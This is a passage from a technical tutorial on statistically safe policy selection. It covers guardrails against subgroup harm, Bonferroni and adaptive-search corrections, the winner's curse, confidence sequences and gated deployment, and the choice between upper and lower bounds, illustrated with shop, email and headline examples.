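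With more data, the shop also gives up less improvement by being cautious. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* proves that its gate eventually picks the best policy on a fixed list as the number of records grows. With few records, the gate tends to choose smaller changes than a method that maximises the estimate. Because the proof is about large samples, the shop cannot use it to work out how long it will have to wait. An older method, conservative policy iteration, guarantees an improvement within a fixed amount of data if the current policy is far enough from the best one. According to Thomas, it needed more data to make a single change on the grid task than his own methods needed to get close to the best policy.

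### Harm that an average hides

A candidate can pass comfortably while making some people worse off. Suppose a new email policy gains €3 per customer from 90% of customers and loses €10 per customer from the other 10%. The average gain is €1.70. With 10,000 paired records and a standard deviation of €20 within each group, the 95% interval runs from about €1.30 to €2.10. The policy therefore passes at τ = 0, and more data would make that result more certain.

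To detect the harm, the analyst needs a separate interval for each group. The smaller group has 1,000 records, and its interval runs from about −€11.20 to −€8.80, which is clearly a loss. *SNPL* (2025) builds such a check into the gate. It separates the goal, which the new policy should improve, from guardrails, which are other results the policy must not damage. A candidate passes only if its lower bounds for the goal and every guardrail are above zero. The method picks the passing candidate with the highest estimated goal value, or keeps the baseline if none pass.

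Adding guardrails does not increase the chance of approving a harmful policy if the analyst tests only one candidate, which she chose in advance. A policy that harms a group can pass only if that group's lower bound is too high, which happens at most 2.5% of the time with 95% intervals. *SNPL* needs bounds that hold jointly because it chooses among many candidates.

Guardrails make it harder for good candidates to pass. If the new emails had no effect on the smaller group, the lower bound for that group would be above zero only 2.5% of the time, so the gate would nearly always reject the policy. To allow for this, the shop could set the threshold for that group at −€2 per customer instead of zero. A policy with no effect on the group would then meet the guardrail 88% of the time, while one that lost €2 or more per customer in the group would meet it at most 2.5% of the time. The manager has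 to decide whether a loss of up to €2 per customer is acceptable, since that cannot be determined from the data.

Cho and colleagues show that the gate can also be used to look for people whom an existing policy harms. Suppose a shop sends everyone a voucher and has a score that predicts how much each customer will benefit. The candidate policy sends vouchers only to customers who score above a cutoff. The two policies treat everyone above the cutoff identically, so any gain must come from those below it. If the candidate passes at τ = 0, the shop can conclude, at the stated error rate, that the voucher lowers the average result among customers below the cutoff. Some customers in that group may still benefit.

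## Many candidates, reused logs and repeated checks

The gate's guarantee covers one candidate, chosen without looking at the test records, and one interval, calculated from a log whose size the analyst fixed in advance. Screening rarely meets these conditions. A shop may test twenty rules at once, redesign them after seeing their scores, or recalculate an interval every week until a rule passes. Any of these practices can let bad candidates through far more often than the stated error rate, even if the analyst applies every formula correctly.

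### The best of twenty

With twenty independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true value is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A bad candidate can pass only if its interval lies entirely above its true gain, which happens 2.5% of the time. If all twenty candidates have a true gain exactly at the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is therefore 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰).

The highest estimate is misleading too. Suppose none of the twenty rules saves anything, and each estimated saving has a standard error of €18 a month, as it does with the shop's twelve months of data. If the estimates are independent, a manager who looks only at the highest one will see an apparent saving of about €34 a month on average.

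Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. They also show that the winner's estimate can be wrong in two senses. Suppose the capped rule truly saves €50 a month and the 70% rule saves €40, but the log gives estimates of €45 and €60. The shop picks the 70% rule. Its estimate is €20 above its own true saving and €10 above the best saving available. The difference between those two errors is the regret:

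(estimate − true gain of the chosen rule) − (estimate − best true gain) = regret.

A correction that reduces one error may not reduce the others. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, choosing the treatment with the highest estimate gave the lowest regret. Choosing on one part of the data and estimating on another gave better predictions of the winner's performance, unless the differences between the treatments were large. Such corrections also make the estimate more variable, so a manager may no longer be able to show that the winner beats the current policy.

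### Bounds that hold together

A gate can avoid the problem by using intervals that all hold at once. If every interval contains its true gain, so does the interval of whichever candidate the manager picks. The Bonferroni correction achieves this by giving each of N intervals an error rate of α/N:

P(at least one interval misses) ≤ α/N + … + α/N = α.

This sum is called a union bound. It does not require the intervals to be independent, which matters because the shop replays all its candidates on the same days. For gains with a range of width R, the Hoeffding radius becomes

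R × √(ln(2N/α) / 2n).

The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm, so its cost rises slowly. The next table shows the cost at α = 0.05.

| Candidates | Hoeffding radius relative to one candidate | Records needed to keep the same radius | Multiplier in the normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1× | 1.96 |
| 20 | 1.35 | 1.8× | 3.02 |
| 125 | 1.52 | 2.3× | 3.54 |
| 1,000 | 1.69 | 2.9× | 4.06 |
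| 1,000,000 | 2.18 | 4.7× | 5.45 |

Adding candidates widens a Student's t interval more when the log is small. With the shop's twelve months of data, the radius rises from €40 for one candidate to about €71 for twenty.

Correcting for even a short list of candidates can change the decision. In the shop's original table of four candidates, the capped rule had an interval of €20 to €80 and the 70% rule had one of €5 to €85. If those had been separate 95% normal intervals, correcting for four candidates would make each radius 1.27 times as large. The lower bound would fall to €12 for the capped rule and −€6 for the 70% rule. The two-step rule had chosen the 70% rule, which would no longer pass at τ = 0.

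Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when candidates are very similar. If all twenty were the same rule, the chance of any error would be 0.25%, not 5%. The analyst can reduce this problem by removing near-duplicates before she looks at the log. She can also divide α unequally, for instance by giving half to the candidate she thinks most promising, as long as she does so in advance.

### Candidates designed after seeing the log

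Bonferroni assumes that the analyst wrote her list of candidates before seeing the log. Many searches instead score a candidate, use the result to design the next one, and repeat. Consider a search that makes five opening comparisons and then tries 60 new rules, comparing each with the baseline and with the best rule so far. That makes 125 comparisons, the same number as in the inventory-policy search of Huang and colleagues. Each comparison replays the same 100 days, and daily gains lie between −1 and 1. The simultaneous 95% Hoeffding radius is

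2 × √(ln(2 × 125/0.05) / (2 × 100)) ≈ 0.41.

To pass a threshold of zero, a rule would need an average gain of at least 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Reducing the radius to 0.05 would take about 6,800 days, or nearly 19 years. These figures are calculated as if the days were independent, which they are not.

This radius is wide, but it is still not valid if the search uses earlier scores to build new rules. For example, suppose that every day the shop can order slightly more or slightly less than the baseline. One choice gains 1 and the other loses 1, and nothing predicts which, so every rule has a true gain of zero. The search begins with 124 rules that choose "more" or "less" arbitrarily for each date, and records only whether each rule's average gain was positive or negative. It then builds the 125th rule by a vote. On each date, every earlier rule votes for its own choice if its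 average gain was positive, and for the opposite choice if it was negative.

On the log, the 125th rule has an average gain of about 0.63. Subtracting the radius leaves a lower bound of about 0.21, so the gate passes a worthless rule. Each earlier rule, reversed if necessary, made the lucky choice on about 54% of the logged days. The vote combines these small advantages and makes the lucky choice on about 81% of the logged days, but it has no such advantage on future days.

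A union bound over the 125 rules actually tried cannot prevent this. Each term in the sum limits how often the interval for one fixed rule misses, over all the logs that might have occurred. But the search built the 125th rule to suit this log, and would have built a different one from a different log. The sum would have to include every rule the search might have built. With 124 yes-or-no results there are up to 2¹²⁴ possible final rules, and covering them all requires a radius of about 1.34, more than the largest possible gain. Huang and colleagues' own proof requires replay records that are fresh when the search proposes each candidate.

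People overfit test data in the same way. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to Kaggle competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit models for scoring on a fixed, hidden test set. Comparing those scores with scores on a test set used only once often reveals significant overfitting, even though the entrants never see the test records.

### Three repairs

The analyst can hold back part of the log, evaluate each candidate on new simulation runs, or use a bound that covers every rule the search could return. The next table compares the radii for the 100-day example.

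| What the interval covers | Radius | Valid after an adaptive search? |
|---|---|---|
| The 125 comparisons made, on all 100 days | 0.41 | No |
| One finalist, on 50 days held back | 0.38 | Yes |
| Five finalists, on 50 days held back | 0.46 | Yes |
| Any of 2,400 rules listed in advance, on all 100 days | 0.48 | Yes |
| Every rule the vote could have produced, on all 100 days | 1.34 | Yes, but uninformative |

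If the analyst holds back half the days, she can search the other half however she likes. She then needs an interval for only one finalist, so even with half the data her radius is slightly smaller than the invalid one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this approach with importance weighting. Its search may even use the situations in the test records, but not the outcomes. Like the search of Thomas and colleagues, it favours policies that are likely to pass the later test as well as perform well.

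Fresh data also improve the choice of candidate. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) tests a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites mathematical models so that a solver can solve them faster. It compares ten versions of the search on eight problems. For every search strategy, choosing the final model on separate validation problems gave a larger speedup on unseen problems than keeping the fastest model from training. But when an analyst picks the best of many candidates on validation data, her estimate of its value from those data is still optimistic. She needs either a third set of records or a simultaneous bound over the candidates she compared.

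Splitting the log does not remove bias in the evaluation itself. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) considers analysts who score a policy by a model's predicted outcomes. Even if they use separate models and samples to choose and evaluate the policy, any bias in the evaluation model remains, as it did for the direct method in the shop's email example.

If the shop has a simulator of demand, the search can easily draw new demand sequences for every comparison. With a million independent runs each, the radius for all 125 comparisons falls to about 0.004. But this interval covers the gain in the simulator, not in the shop. If the analyst fitted the simulator to the same 100 days, a rule may still exploit peculiarities of those days that the simulator reproduces.

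Covering the whole class works when the class is small. If the manager decides in advance to consider only rules with one of 60 stock targets and one of 40 order caps, there are 2,400 possible rules, and a bound over all of them remains valid however the analyst searches among them. The approach fails for rules written as free-form programs, because there are more than 2¹²⁴ strings of just twenty characters.

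### Using a holdout more than once

A set of held-back records stops being fresh once its results influence the next candidate. How quickly this happens depends on how much information the search gets from each test. Suppose the search gets only a pass or fail for each candidate and stops at the first pass. Every earlier result is then a failure, so the tenth candidate is always the one the search would propose after nine failures. The analyst could in principle have listed all the candidates beforehand, so a Bonferroni correction over the length of that list is enough. The voting search did so much damage because about half of its answers were positive, which allowed an enormous number of possible sequences of answers.

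*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes the reusable holdout, an algorithm that allows more feedback. It compares a candidate's average on the training set with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with random noise added. The noise limits how much information about individual records reaches the search.

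According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the reusable holdout leaks information whenever an analyst proposes a hypothesis that overfits the training data, so the number of such hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. A shop with 50 days of held-back data cannot work out from that rate how many tests it can run. The paper's own method returns only yes or no, which leaks less information but also gives the search less to learn from.

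The shop can also get fresh data without a special algorithm. It can stop changing a rule and wait, since records that arrive later cannot have influenced the rule's design. But the manager will then want to look at the results as they come in.

### Checking until the result looks good

Suppose a candidate has no real gain, and an analyst tests it at a 5% error rate, stopping as soon as she finds a significant difference. The chance of a false positive is about 19% if she checks at ten equally spaced sample sizes, and about 25% if she checks at twenty. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out that the chance approaches 100% if she keeps checking indefinitely.

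This happens because an ordinary interval accounts for error only at a sample size chosen in advance. The running average moves up and down as records arrive, and an analyst who can choose when to stop will tend to stop at an extreme, even with no intention to cheat. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an analyst whose candidate looks promising but whose interval is inconclusive, so she collects more data and recalculates. Her final sample size then depends on the earlier results, which makes the ordinary interval invalid.

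*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates repeated checks in surveys that ask people to choose between two profiles. The profiles' attributes had no effect on the simulated choices. Checking ordinary p-values after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500, severely inflated the false positive rate. A method designed for continuous checking kept the rate below 5%.

*Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* recommends a Bayesian test instead. If the analyst acts when the odds in favour of a real effect reach 19 to 1, she has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, whatever rule she used to stop. But this holds only if her prior distribution for the size of gains is correct. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, keep the usual frequentist guarantee. They aim to give users of A/B tests the same dashboard of p-values and intervals, but with numbers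 that are valid whenever someone decides to act on them.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. For a gain G, it satisfies

P(Lₜ ≤ G ≤ Uₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − α.

An ordinary interval guarantees P(Lₜ ≤ G ≤ Uₜ) ≥ 1 − α only for each t separately. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) trace confidence sequences back to Darling and Robbins in 1967. They show that the definition of a confidence sequence is equivalent to having a valid interval at any stopping time, even if the analyst decides when to stop by looking at the data.

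The betting game that produced intervals for a fixed log also produces confidence sequences. If the gambler starts with €1 and bets against a value v that is the true mean, the game is fair, and Markov's inequality limits her chance of having at least €20 at one chosen moment to 1/20. Ville's inequality is stronger because it limits her chance of ever reaching €20 to 1/20.

To see why, suppose she stops playing as soon as she has €20. No rule for when to quit can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so her expected wealth is still at most €1. If her chance of reaching €20 were greater than 1/20, her expected wealth would exceed €1, which is impossible.

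The analyst imagines one such gambler for every possible value v, and permanently rules out v once that gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. The values that remain at time t form the interval, so it can never widen. The gambler for the true value has probability at most α of ever reaching that wealth, so the interval contains the true value at all times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α.

Karampatziakis and colleagues apply this to importance weighting. Their gambler's wealth after t records is the product, over those records, of

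1 + λ₁(wᵢ − 1) + λ₂(wᵢrᵢ − v),

where wᵢ is the importance weight and rᵢ the reward. The gambler can bet that the weighted rewards differ from v on average, and also that the weights differ from 1. If v is the candidate's true value, both bets are fair. She may change λ₁ and λ₂ for each record, but must choose them from earlier records only. To cover both ends of the interval, she puts half her money on the true value being higher than v and half on its being lower. Any choice of bets that keeps her wealth from going negative gives a valid sequence, while good bets give a narrow one.

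Betting on the weights is useful because their average in any particular log differs from their expected value, which is 1 by definition, and that difference helps to explain errors in the weighted rewards. Karampatziakis and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial sequences, each with 100,000 records and weights of up to 100. When the gambler placed both bets, the share of sequences in which the intervals always contained the true value fell close to the intended 95%. Without the bet on the weights, the share stayed higher, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

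### Gated deployment

Gated deployment uses a confidence sequence to decide when a new policy may replace the current one. In the version that Karampatziakis and colleagues propose, the current policy is also the logging policy, and its choices must include some randomness. The procedure works as follows:

1. Fix the candidate policy and place it in a staging area, where it serves no users.
2. Let the current policy continue to run, and record each situation, action, propensity and reward.
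3. For each new record, calculate the weight w and the difference wr − r. Its expected value is the candidate's gain, because wr has the candidate's value as its mean and r has the current policy's.
4. Update the confidence sequence for the gain.
5. Deploy the candidate if the lower bound rises above zero, and discard it if the upper bound falls below zero. Otherwise, keep collecting data.

In the shop's email example, suppose a regular customer receives a discount with propensity 0.2 and spends €30. The candidate always sends discounts, so the weight is 5 and the record contributes 5 × 30 − 30 = €120 to the estimated gain. A regular customer who receives free delivery and spends €26 has a weight of 0 and contributes −€26. The method needs rewards between 0 and 1, so the analyst first divides all spending by the largest possible amount.

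Karampatziakis and colleagues tested the procedure on images of handwritten digits. An action was a guess at the digit, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. They trained both policies on a million images, using a simple classifier for the current policy and a more flexible one for the candidate, and used other images for the test. The current policy guessed at random 10% of the time, which kept every weight at or below 100.

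The candidate's true gain was about 0.17. Averaged over five runs, the lower bound rose above zero after 657 records, at an error rate of 1%. An A/B test monitored with a confidence sequence needed only 440 records, 220 for each policy, because its rewards needed no weights and so varied less. But the test had to use the candidate for 220 guesses before anyone knew whether the candidate was better. A worse candidate would have lowered the expected reward on those guesses, whereas the staging area would have exposed nobody to it.

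The comparison makes gated deployment look slightly better than it is, because about 66 of the 657 guesses were random and most of those would have been wrong. A company whose current policy already includes some randomness wouldn't add any errors this way, but one with a deterministic policy would have to introduce randomness. The gain of 17 percentage points was also very large. Since the width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, a gain one tenth as large would take about a hundred times as many records to detect.

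### When the logging policy changes

Many websites run policies that learn, so the propensities change from day to day. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that confidence sequences still work if the analyst uses the propensity that applied when the system took each action. The expected weighted reward, given everything that happened earlier, is then still the candidate's value, which is the condition the confidence sequence relies on.

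The learning policy must keep some randomness, which rules out algorithms that always take the action with the highest upper confidence bound. Past data fully determine their choice, so every other action has a propensity of zero. Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, is suitable if the analyst can calculate those probabilities.

The method also does not require knowing the largest possible weight. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial in which nearly all the weights for a new treatment are 5, but those for a small high-risk group are 1,000. The width of their interval depends on the variation that actually occurs, not on the maximum weight. A model that predicts rewards can reduce that variation, as in doubly robust estimation, but they have to limit the size of its predictions to keep the gambler's losses bounded. A looser limit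 gives narrower intervals in long logs but wider ones at the start.

Another version allows the policy's value to drift over time. The confidence sequence then covers the average value over the records so far, which may differ from next month's value. All these results assume that earlier actions do not affect later situations. Stock orders do affect later situations, so the shop would have to apply a confidence sequence to its replayed monthly savings.

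A related choice arises when a log contains different groups in the wrong proportions. Suppose 90% of the emails in a log went to new customers, but the shop cares about an equal mix of new and regular ones. It could calculate a confidence sequence for each group and combine them, but it would have to divide α between the groups. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) notes that a single weighted sequence avoids this division. Each regular customer would get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each new one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The single sequence can be much more efficient, but it requires known sampling probabilities and performs poorly if some weights are large.

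### Several candidates in the staging area

Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, combines confidence sequences with the Bonferroni correction. With m policies on the list, each gets a confidence sequence with an error rate of α/m. At any time, the analyst keeps the policies whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound on the list:

Sₜ = {π : Uₜ(π) ≥ the largest Lₜ on the list}.

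With probability at least 1 − α, this set contains the best policy at every check, no matter how many checks the analyst makes. If the shop includes its current rule on the list and that rule is eliminated, the shop can conclude that at least one candidate is better.

Molitor applied the method to an experiment that had tested ways to discourage people from sharing misinformation, with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the eight policies gave everyone the same treatment. The method eliminated video training and one set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 users, two more treatments at about 4,000 and 11,000, and the control condition at about 13,000. Three policies remained at the end, including the two that the original study had found most effective, so the full sample was not enough to identify the best one.

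The guarantee covers a list of rules fixed in advance. A shop that designs a new rule every month can extend it by starting each rule's sequence with the records that arrive after its design is final, and by giving the rules shares of α that never total more than α. For instance, the jth rule could receive 6/(π²j²) of α, where π is the number 3.14…, because these shares sum to 1 over an infinite list. The tenth rule would then get about 0.6% of α, and its Hoeffding radius for a single look would be 1.54 times that of a candidate tested alone.

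### The price in width

Howard and colleagues give a simple formula for a 95% confidence sequence. If gains lie between −1 and 1, the radius after t records is

1.7 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/0.05)) / t).

The double logarithm grows very slowly, so allowing unlimited checks adds little to the radius as the log gets longer. After 10,000 records the radius is 0.042, which is 1.55 times Hoeffding's radius for a single look and 2.1 times the widest possible normal radius. Howard and colleagues also calculate a narrower sequence numerically, which stays within twice the normal width while the sample size grows by a factor of 100,000.

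Much of that price pays for checks that nobody will ever make. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, therefore limit the guarantee to a chosen range of sample sizes, from a first possible check at m records to a last one at Δ × m. Their basic interval has the form

X̄ₜ ± c × s/√t,

where s is the sample standard deviation and the multiplier c depends on Δ. If Δ is 1, there is only one check and c is the usual 1.96. It works out at about 2.5 if the log can double after the first check, and about 2.8 if it can grow tenfold.

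The next table compares the methods for gains that are always either −1 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.

| Method | When the analyst may check | 95% radius after 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | Once, at 10,000 records | 0.020 |
| Hoeffding | Once, at 10,000 records | 0.027 |
| Normal interval with Bonferroni | At ten planned sample sizes | 0.028 |
| Confidence horizon | At any time from 1,000 to 10,000 records | 0.028 |
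| Howard and colleagues' formula | At any time, without limit | 0.042 |

The confidence horizon allows unlimited checks within its range and widens the interval about as much as a Bonferroni correction for ten checks. Another version saves most of the error rate for the end. Its radius is about 0.022 after 10,000 records, but at the first possible check, after 1,000 records, it is about 0.22, compared with 0.09 for the basic version. It suits a manager who expects to use all the data and would stop early only for a dramatic result. Like the normal interval, both versions rely on large-sample approximations. In Mathis and Waudby-Smith's simulation with six treatments, coverage was close to 95% for each treatment but slightly below it for some.

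Confidence sequences have wider intervals, but they can require fewer records because the analyst can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Molitor simulated studies with a fixed sample size chosen to give a 90% chance of identifying the best of ten policies, given an assumed gap between the best and the second best. When the true gap was 25% larger than assumed, confidence sequences identified the best policy with about 20% fewer records on average than the fixed sample size. When the gap was two to three times the assumed size, they used roughly 60% to 80% fewer.

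## Upper bounds among the survivors

A gate often lets several candidates through, but the shop can launch only one. The lower bounds show that every survivor clears the threshold, but not which is best. Upper bounds can help in two ways. Elimination drops any policy whose upper bound is below another policy's lower bound, and it never drops the best policy if the intervals are correct. Ranking picks the policy with the highest upper bound. It can still pick the wrong one, and it makes most sense when the shop can learn from its choice and switch policies later.

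Most of the examples below use two of the shop's earlier candidates, A and B, with gains measured as a share of the current rule's costs. A's interval is [0.08, 0.12] and B's is [0.03, 0.15], so both pass at τ = 0.02.

### Dropping policies that cannot be best

Let π\* be the survivor with the highest true gain. If every interval contains its true gain, then for any other survivor π

U(π\*) ≥ G(π\*) ≥ G(π) ≥ L(π).

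When the coverage event holds, the best policy's upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound, so it is not eliminated. The chance of eliminating the best policy is therefore at most the chance that the coverage event fails, however many policies the shop drops.

If another survivor, D, had an interval of [0.03, 0.07], the shop could drop it, because D's upper bound is below A's lower bound of 0.08. A and B both stay because their intervals overlap. Elimination often leaves several policies, as it did in Molitor's misinformation experiment, so it is better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to making a final choice. Shekhar and Howard use it to shortlist advertising rules.

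The gate compares each candidate with the baseline, whereas elimination compares the candidates with each other. D can therefore pass the gate even though it cannot be the best policy, and the gate rejects the earlier candidate C, with an interval of [0.01, 0.23], which might be the best. If C's gain is really 0.23 and A's is 0.08, launching A gives the shop 0.15 less than launching C would. The regret calculations below leave out this loss because they compare the chosen policy only with the other survivors.

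Pairing helps here as it did in comparisons with the baseline. Suppose the shop compares order caps of 15 and 18 units. Monthly costs under each rule have a standard deviation of €200, and their correlation is 0.99. With a separate t interval of radius €40 for each rule, the shop could eliminate one only if the estimates were more than €80 apart. The t interval for the difference between the two rules has a radius of about €18, so the shop can eliminate one if the estimates are more than €18 apart.

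Ten survivors form 45 pairs, so these paired comparisons add 45 intervals to the original ten. Under a Bonferroni correction, going from 10 to 55 intervals makes each normal interval about 18% wider.

### How much each choice can cost

The shop could choose among the remaining policies by upper bound, by lower bound or by estimate. The estimate at the middle of an interval is Ĝ, the radius is r, and the policy the shop picks is π̂. If the coverage event holds, the regret of each method is bounded.

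If π̂ has the highest upper bound, then

G(π\*) ≤ U(π\*) ≤ U(π̂) = L(π̂) + 2r(π̂) ≤ G(π̂) + 2r(π̂).

The regret is therefore at most twice the radius of the policy the shop picks. If π̂ has the highest lower bound, then

G(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π\*) = U(π\*) − 2r(π\*) ≥ G(π\*) − 2r(π\*),

so the regret is at most twice the radius of the best policy. If π̂ has the highest estimate, then

G(π\*) ≤ Ĝ(π\*) + r(π\*) ≤ Ĝ(π̂) + r(π\*) ≤ G(π̂) + r(π̂) + r(π\*),

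and the limit is the sum of the two radii.

For A and B, the worst possible regret is smaller than some of these limits. If the shop picks A, the worst case is that A gains 0.08 when B would have gained 0.15, a regret of 0.07. If it picks B, the worst case is that B gains 0.03 when A would have gained 0.12, a regret of 0.09.

| Choose by | Limit on regret | Choice between A and B | Worst possible regret |
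|---|---|---|---|
| Highest upper bound | 2r(π̂) | B | 0.09 |
| Highest lower bound | 2r(π\*) | A | 0.07 |
| Highest estimate | r(π̂) + r(π\*) | A | 0.07 |

The manager can calculate the limit for the highest upper bound because she knows which policy she picked, but to calculate the limit for the highest lower bound she would need to know which policy is best. The limit for the highest lower bound, however, does not depend on how uncertain the other policies are. If she adds a poor policy with a very wide interval to the list, that policy may well have the highest upper bound but is unlikely to have the highest lower bound.

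*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a slightly sharper version of this limit. The regret of choosing by lower bound is at most G(π\*) − L(π\*), the amount by which the lower bound understates the best policy's value. By the same argument, the chosen policy falls short of any other policy π by at most G(π) − L(π). So even if the best policy has a wide interval, the chosen policy will be nearly as good as any near-best policy with a narrow interval.

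### Guaranteed gain or smallest regret

Choosing by lower bound gives the largest guaranteed gain, which Jiang and Xie point out is a different aim from minimizing the worst possible regret. Suppose B's interval ran from 0.07 to 0.19. A would still have the higher lower bound, but the regret from choosing A could now be as high as 0.19 − 0.08 = 0.11, compared with at most 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05 from choosing B. A manager who must meet a budget would prefer A, and one who wants to avoid missing a large improvement would prefer B.

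With only two survivors, the policy with the higher estimate always has the smaller worst-case regret. The worst-case regret is U(B) − L(A) for picking A and U(A) − L(B) for picking B. The first is smaller exactly when L(A) + U(A) > L(B) + U(B), that is, when A has the higher estimate. With three or more survivors, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret always has either the highest upper bound or the highest lower bound, so the manager only needs to compare those policies.

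Choosing at random can reduce the worst-case expected regret further. With the original intervals, if the shop launches A with probability 0.5625 and B otherwise, its expected regret is at most 0.5625 × 0.07 if B is better and 0.4375 × 0.09 if A is better, which is about 0.039 either way. This is an average over the random choice, so it may not be very reassuring to a manager who launches one rule for one year and could still lose 0.07 or 0.09.

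### When the choices coincide

If every policy has the same radius, the policy with the highest estimate also has the highest upper and lower bounds, because adding the radius to every estimate, or subtracting it, doesn't change their order.

A Hoeffding radius ignores how much each candidate's gains vary, so it is the same for every candidate when the shop replays them all on the same records and uses the same range for every gain. The main formula of Huang and colleagues has a common radius of this kind, so ranking their survivors by upper bound gives the same order as ranking them by estimate.

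The gate also becomes simpler. A policy passes if its estimate is at least τ + r, so the shop can check only the highest estimate. If that policy passes, the shop launches it; otherwise, no candidate passes.

The choices can differ when the radius depends on the data, as it does in empirical Bernstein, normal and t intervals. B's interval might be three times as wide as A's because B's orders differ greatly from the current rule's, so its daily savings vary more. A rule that changes only a few orders would tend to have a narrow interval, so ranking by upper bound tends to favour bigger changes, even if their estimated gain is slightly lower.

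### The case for optimism

Choosing the action with the highest upper bound is a standard method in online learning, where a program repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. Suppose a website shows each visitor the headline with the highest upper bound on its click rate. The site earns clicks if that headline is good, and otherwise the new data lower its upper bound until another headline has a higher one. If the site chose by lower bound instead, it could keep showing a worse headline because it may never try a better one with little data.

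The regret calculation shows why this works. If a headline's radius is c/√m after m showings, each showing costs at most twice that. The first M showings together cost at most

2c × (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√M) ≤ 4c√M,

or 4c/√M per showing on average, which shrinks towards zero as the site collects more data.

A similar calculation can favour B over A. Suppose A is known to save the shop €100 a month, and B is equally likely to save €50 or €130. B saves €90 on average, so for a single month A is better by €10. But suppose one month is enough to reveal B's true saving, and the shop can then switch. If it starts with B, it saves €10 less on average in the first month than it would with A. Half the time it then keeps B and saves an extra €30 a month, and otherwise it switches to A. Over twelve months, starting with B is better by −10 + 11 × (30/2) = €155 on average.

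This argument fails if the shop makes a single irreversible launch, because it has no later choice to improve. The twelve-month figures would then be €1,080 for B and €1,200 for A.

The argument also works only if the shop learns something from the launch that it could not learn otherwise. With full recomputation, it mostly does not. If the shop launches A and records next month's demand, it can replay B on that demand and learn as much about B's costs as if it had launched B. In the headline example, a headline's interval is wide because the site has rarely shown it, but in the shop's replay every rule has the same number of records. B's interval is wider only because its savings vary more, and launching B would not change that.

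A launch could reveal things that a replay leaves out, such as whether staff follow the new routine. But B's replayed upper bound does not measure uncertainty about them, so it gives no reason to expect that launching B would reveal more about them than launching A.

The argument is stronger for the shop's email offers, because customers who receive free delivery do not reveal what they would have spent with a discount. In the earlier example, the plain weighted estimate from 800 logged records had a standard deviation of €1.55. If the shop sent the discount to 800 customers, their average spending would have a standard deviation of €0.35, so each live record would be worth about 19 logged ones. If the analyst subtracted the best constant β before weighting, however, a live record would be worth only about 1.5 logged ones, so an optimistic launch is less valuable when the analyst has already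 used the log well.

### Why no choice is always better

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare optimistic, pessimistic and neutral choices when the data are fixed. In their setting, a log contains nᵢ independent rewards for each of k actions, and the analyst must pick one action. She chooses the highest value of

(average reward of action i) + α/√nᵢ.

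A positive α ranks actions by an upper bound, a negative α ranks them by a lower bound, and α = 0 ranks them by their averages. All of these choices provably have nearly the same worst-case regret. This regret shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of records for the least-tested action, and no method can improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

This happens because the worst case is a difficult problem for every method. On a particular problem, the results can be very different. Let Δᵢ be the gap between action i's expected reward and the best one, and rᵢ its radius. Apart from a small allowance for failed intervals, Xiao and colleagues' limits on the expected regret are

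lower bound: the smallest value over i of Δᵢ + 2rᵢ

upper bound: the smallest value over i of Δᵢ + 2 × (largest radius among actions worse than i)

estimate: the smallest value over i of Δᵢ + rᵢ + (largest radius among actions worse than i).

Choosing by lower bound works well if the log contains plenty of data on at least one good action, and choosing by upper bound works well if it contains plenty on all the bad ones.

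Suppose a website has ten headlines, one with a true click rate of 10% and nine with a rate of 2%. In one log, the site showed the good headline 10,000 times and each of the others 25 times. In another, it showed the good headline 25 times and each of the others 10,000 times. The simultaneous 95% Hoeffding radius is about 1.7 percentage points for a headline shown 10,000 times and 35 points for one shown 25 times.

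| Choose by | Good headline shown 10,000 times | Good headline shown 25 times |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lower bound | Good headline | Poor headline |
| Highest estimate | Good headline in about 89% of logs | Good headline in about 93% of logs |
| Highest upper bound | Poor headline | Good headline |

The entries for the bounds hold in almost every log. In the first log, the poor headlines have upper bounds of at least 35%, even if nobody clicked on them. In the second log, the good headline has so little data that its lower bound is almost always below zero.

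Xiao and colleagues argue that logs of the first kind are more common. Suppose a random m of the k actions have unlimited data and the others have one record each. The probability that the regret limit is smaller for lower bounds than for upper bounds is at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

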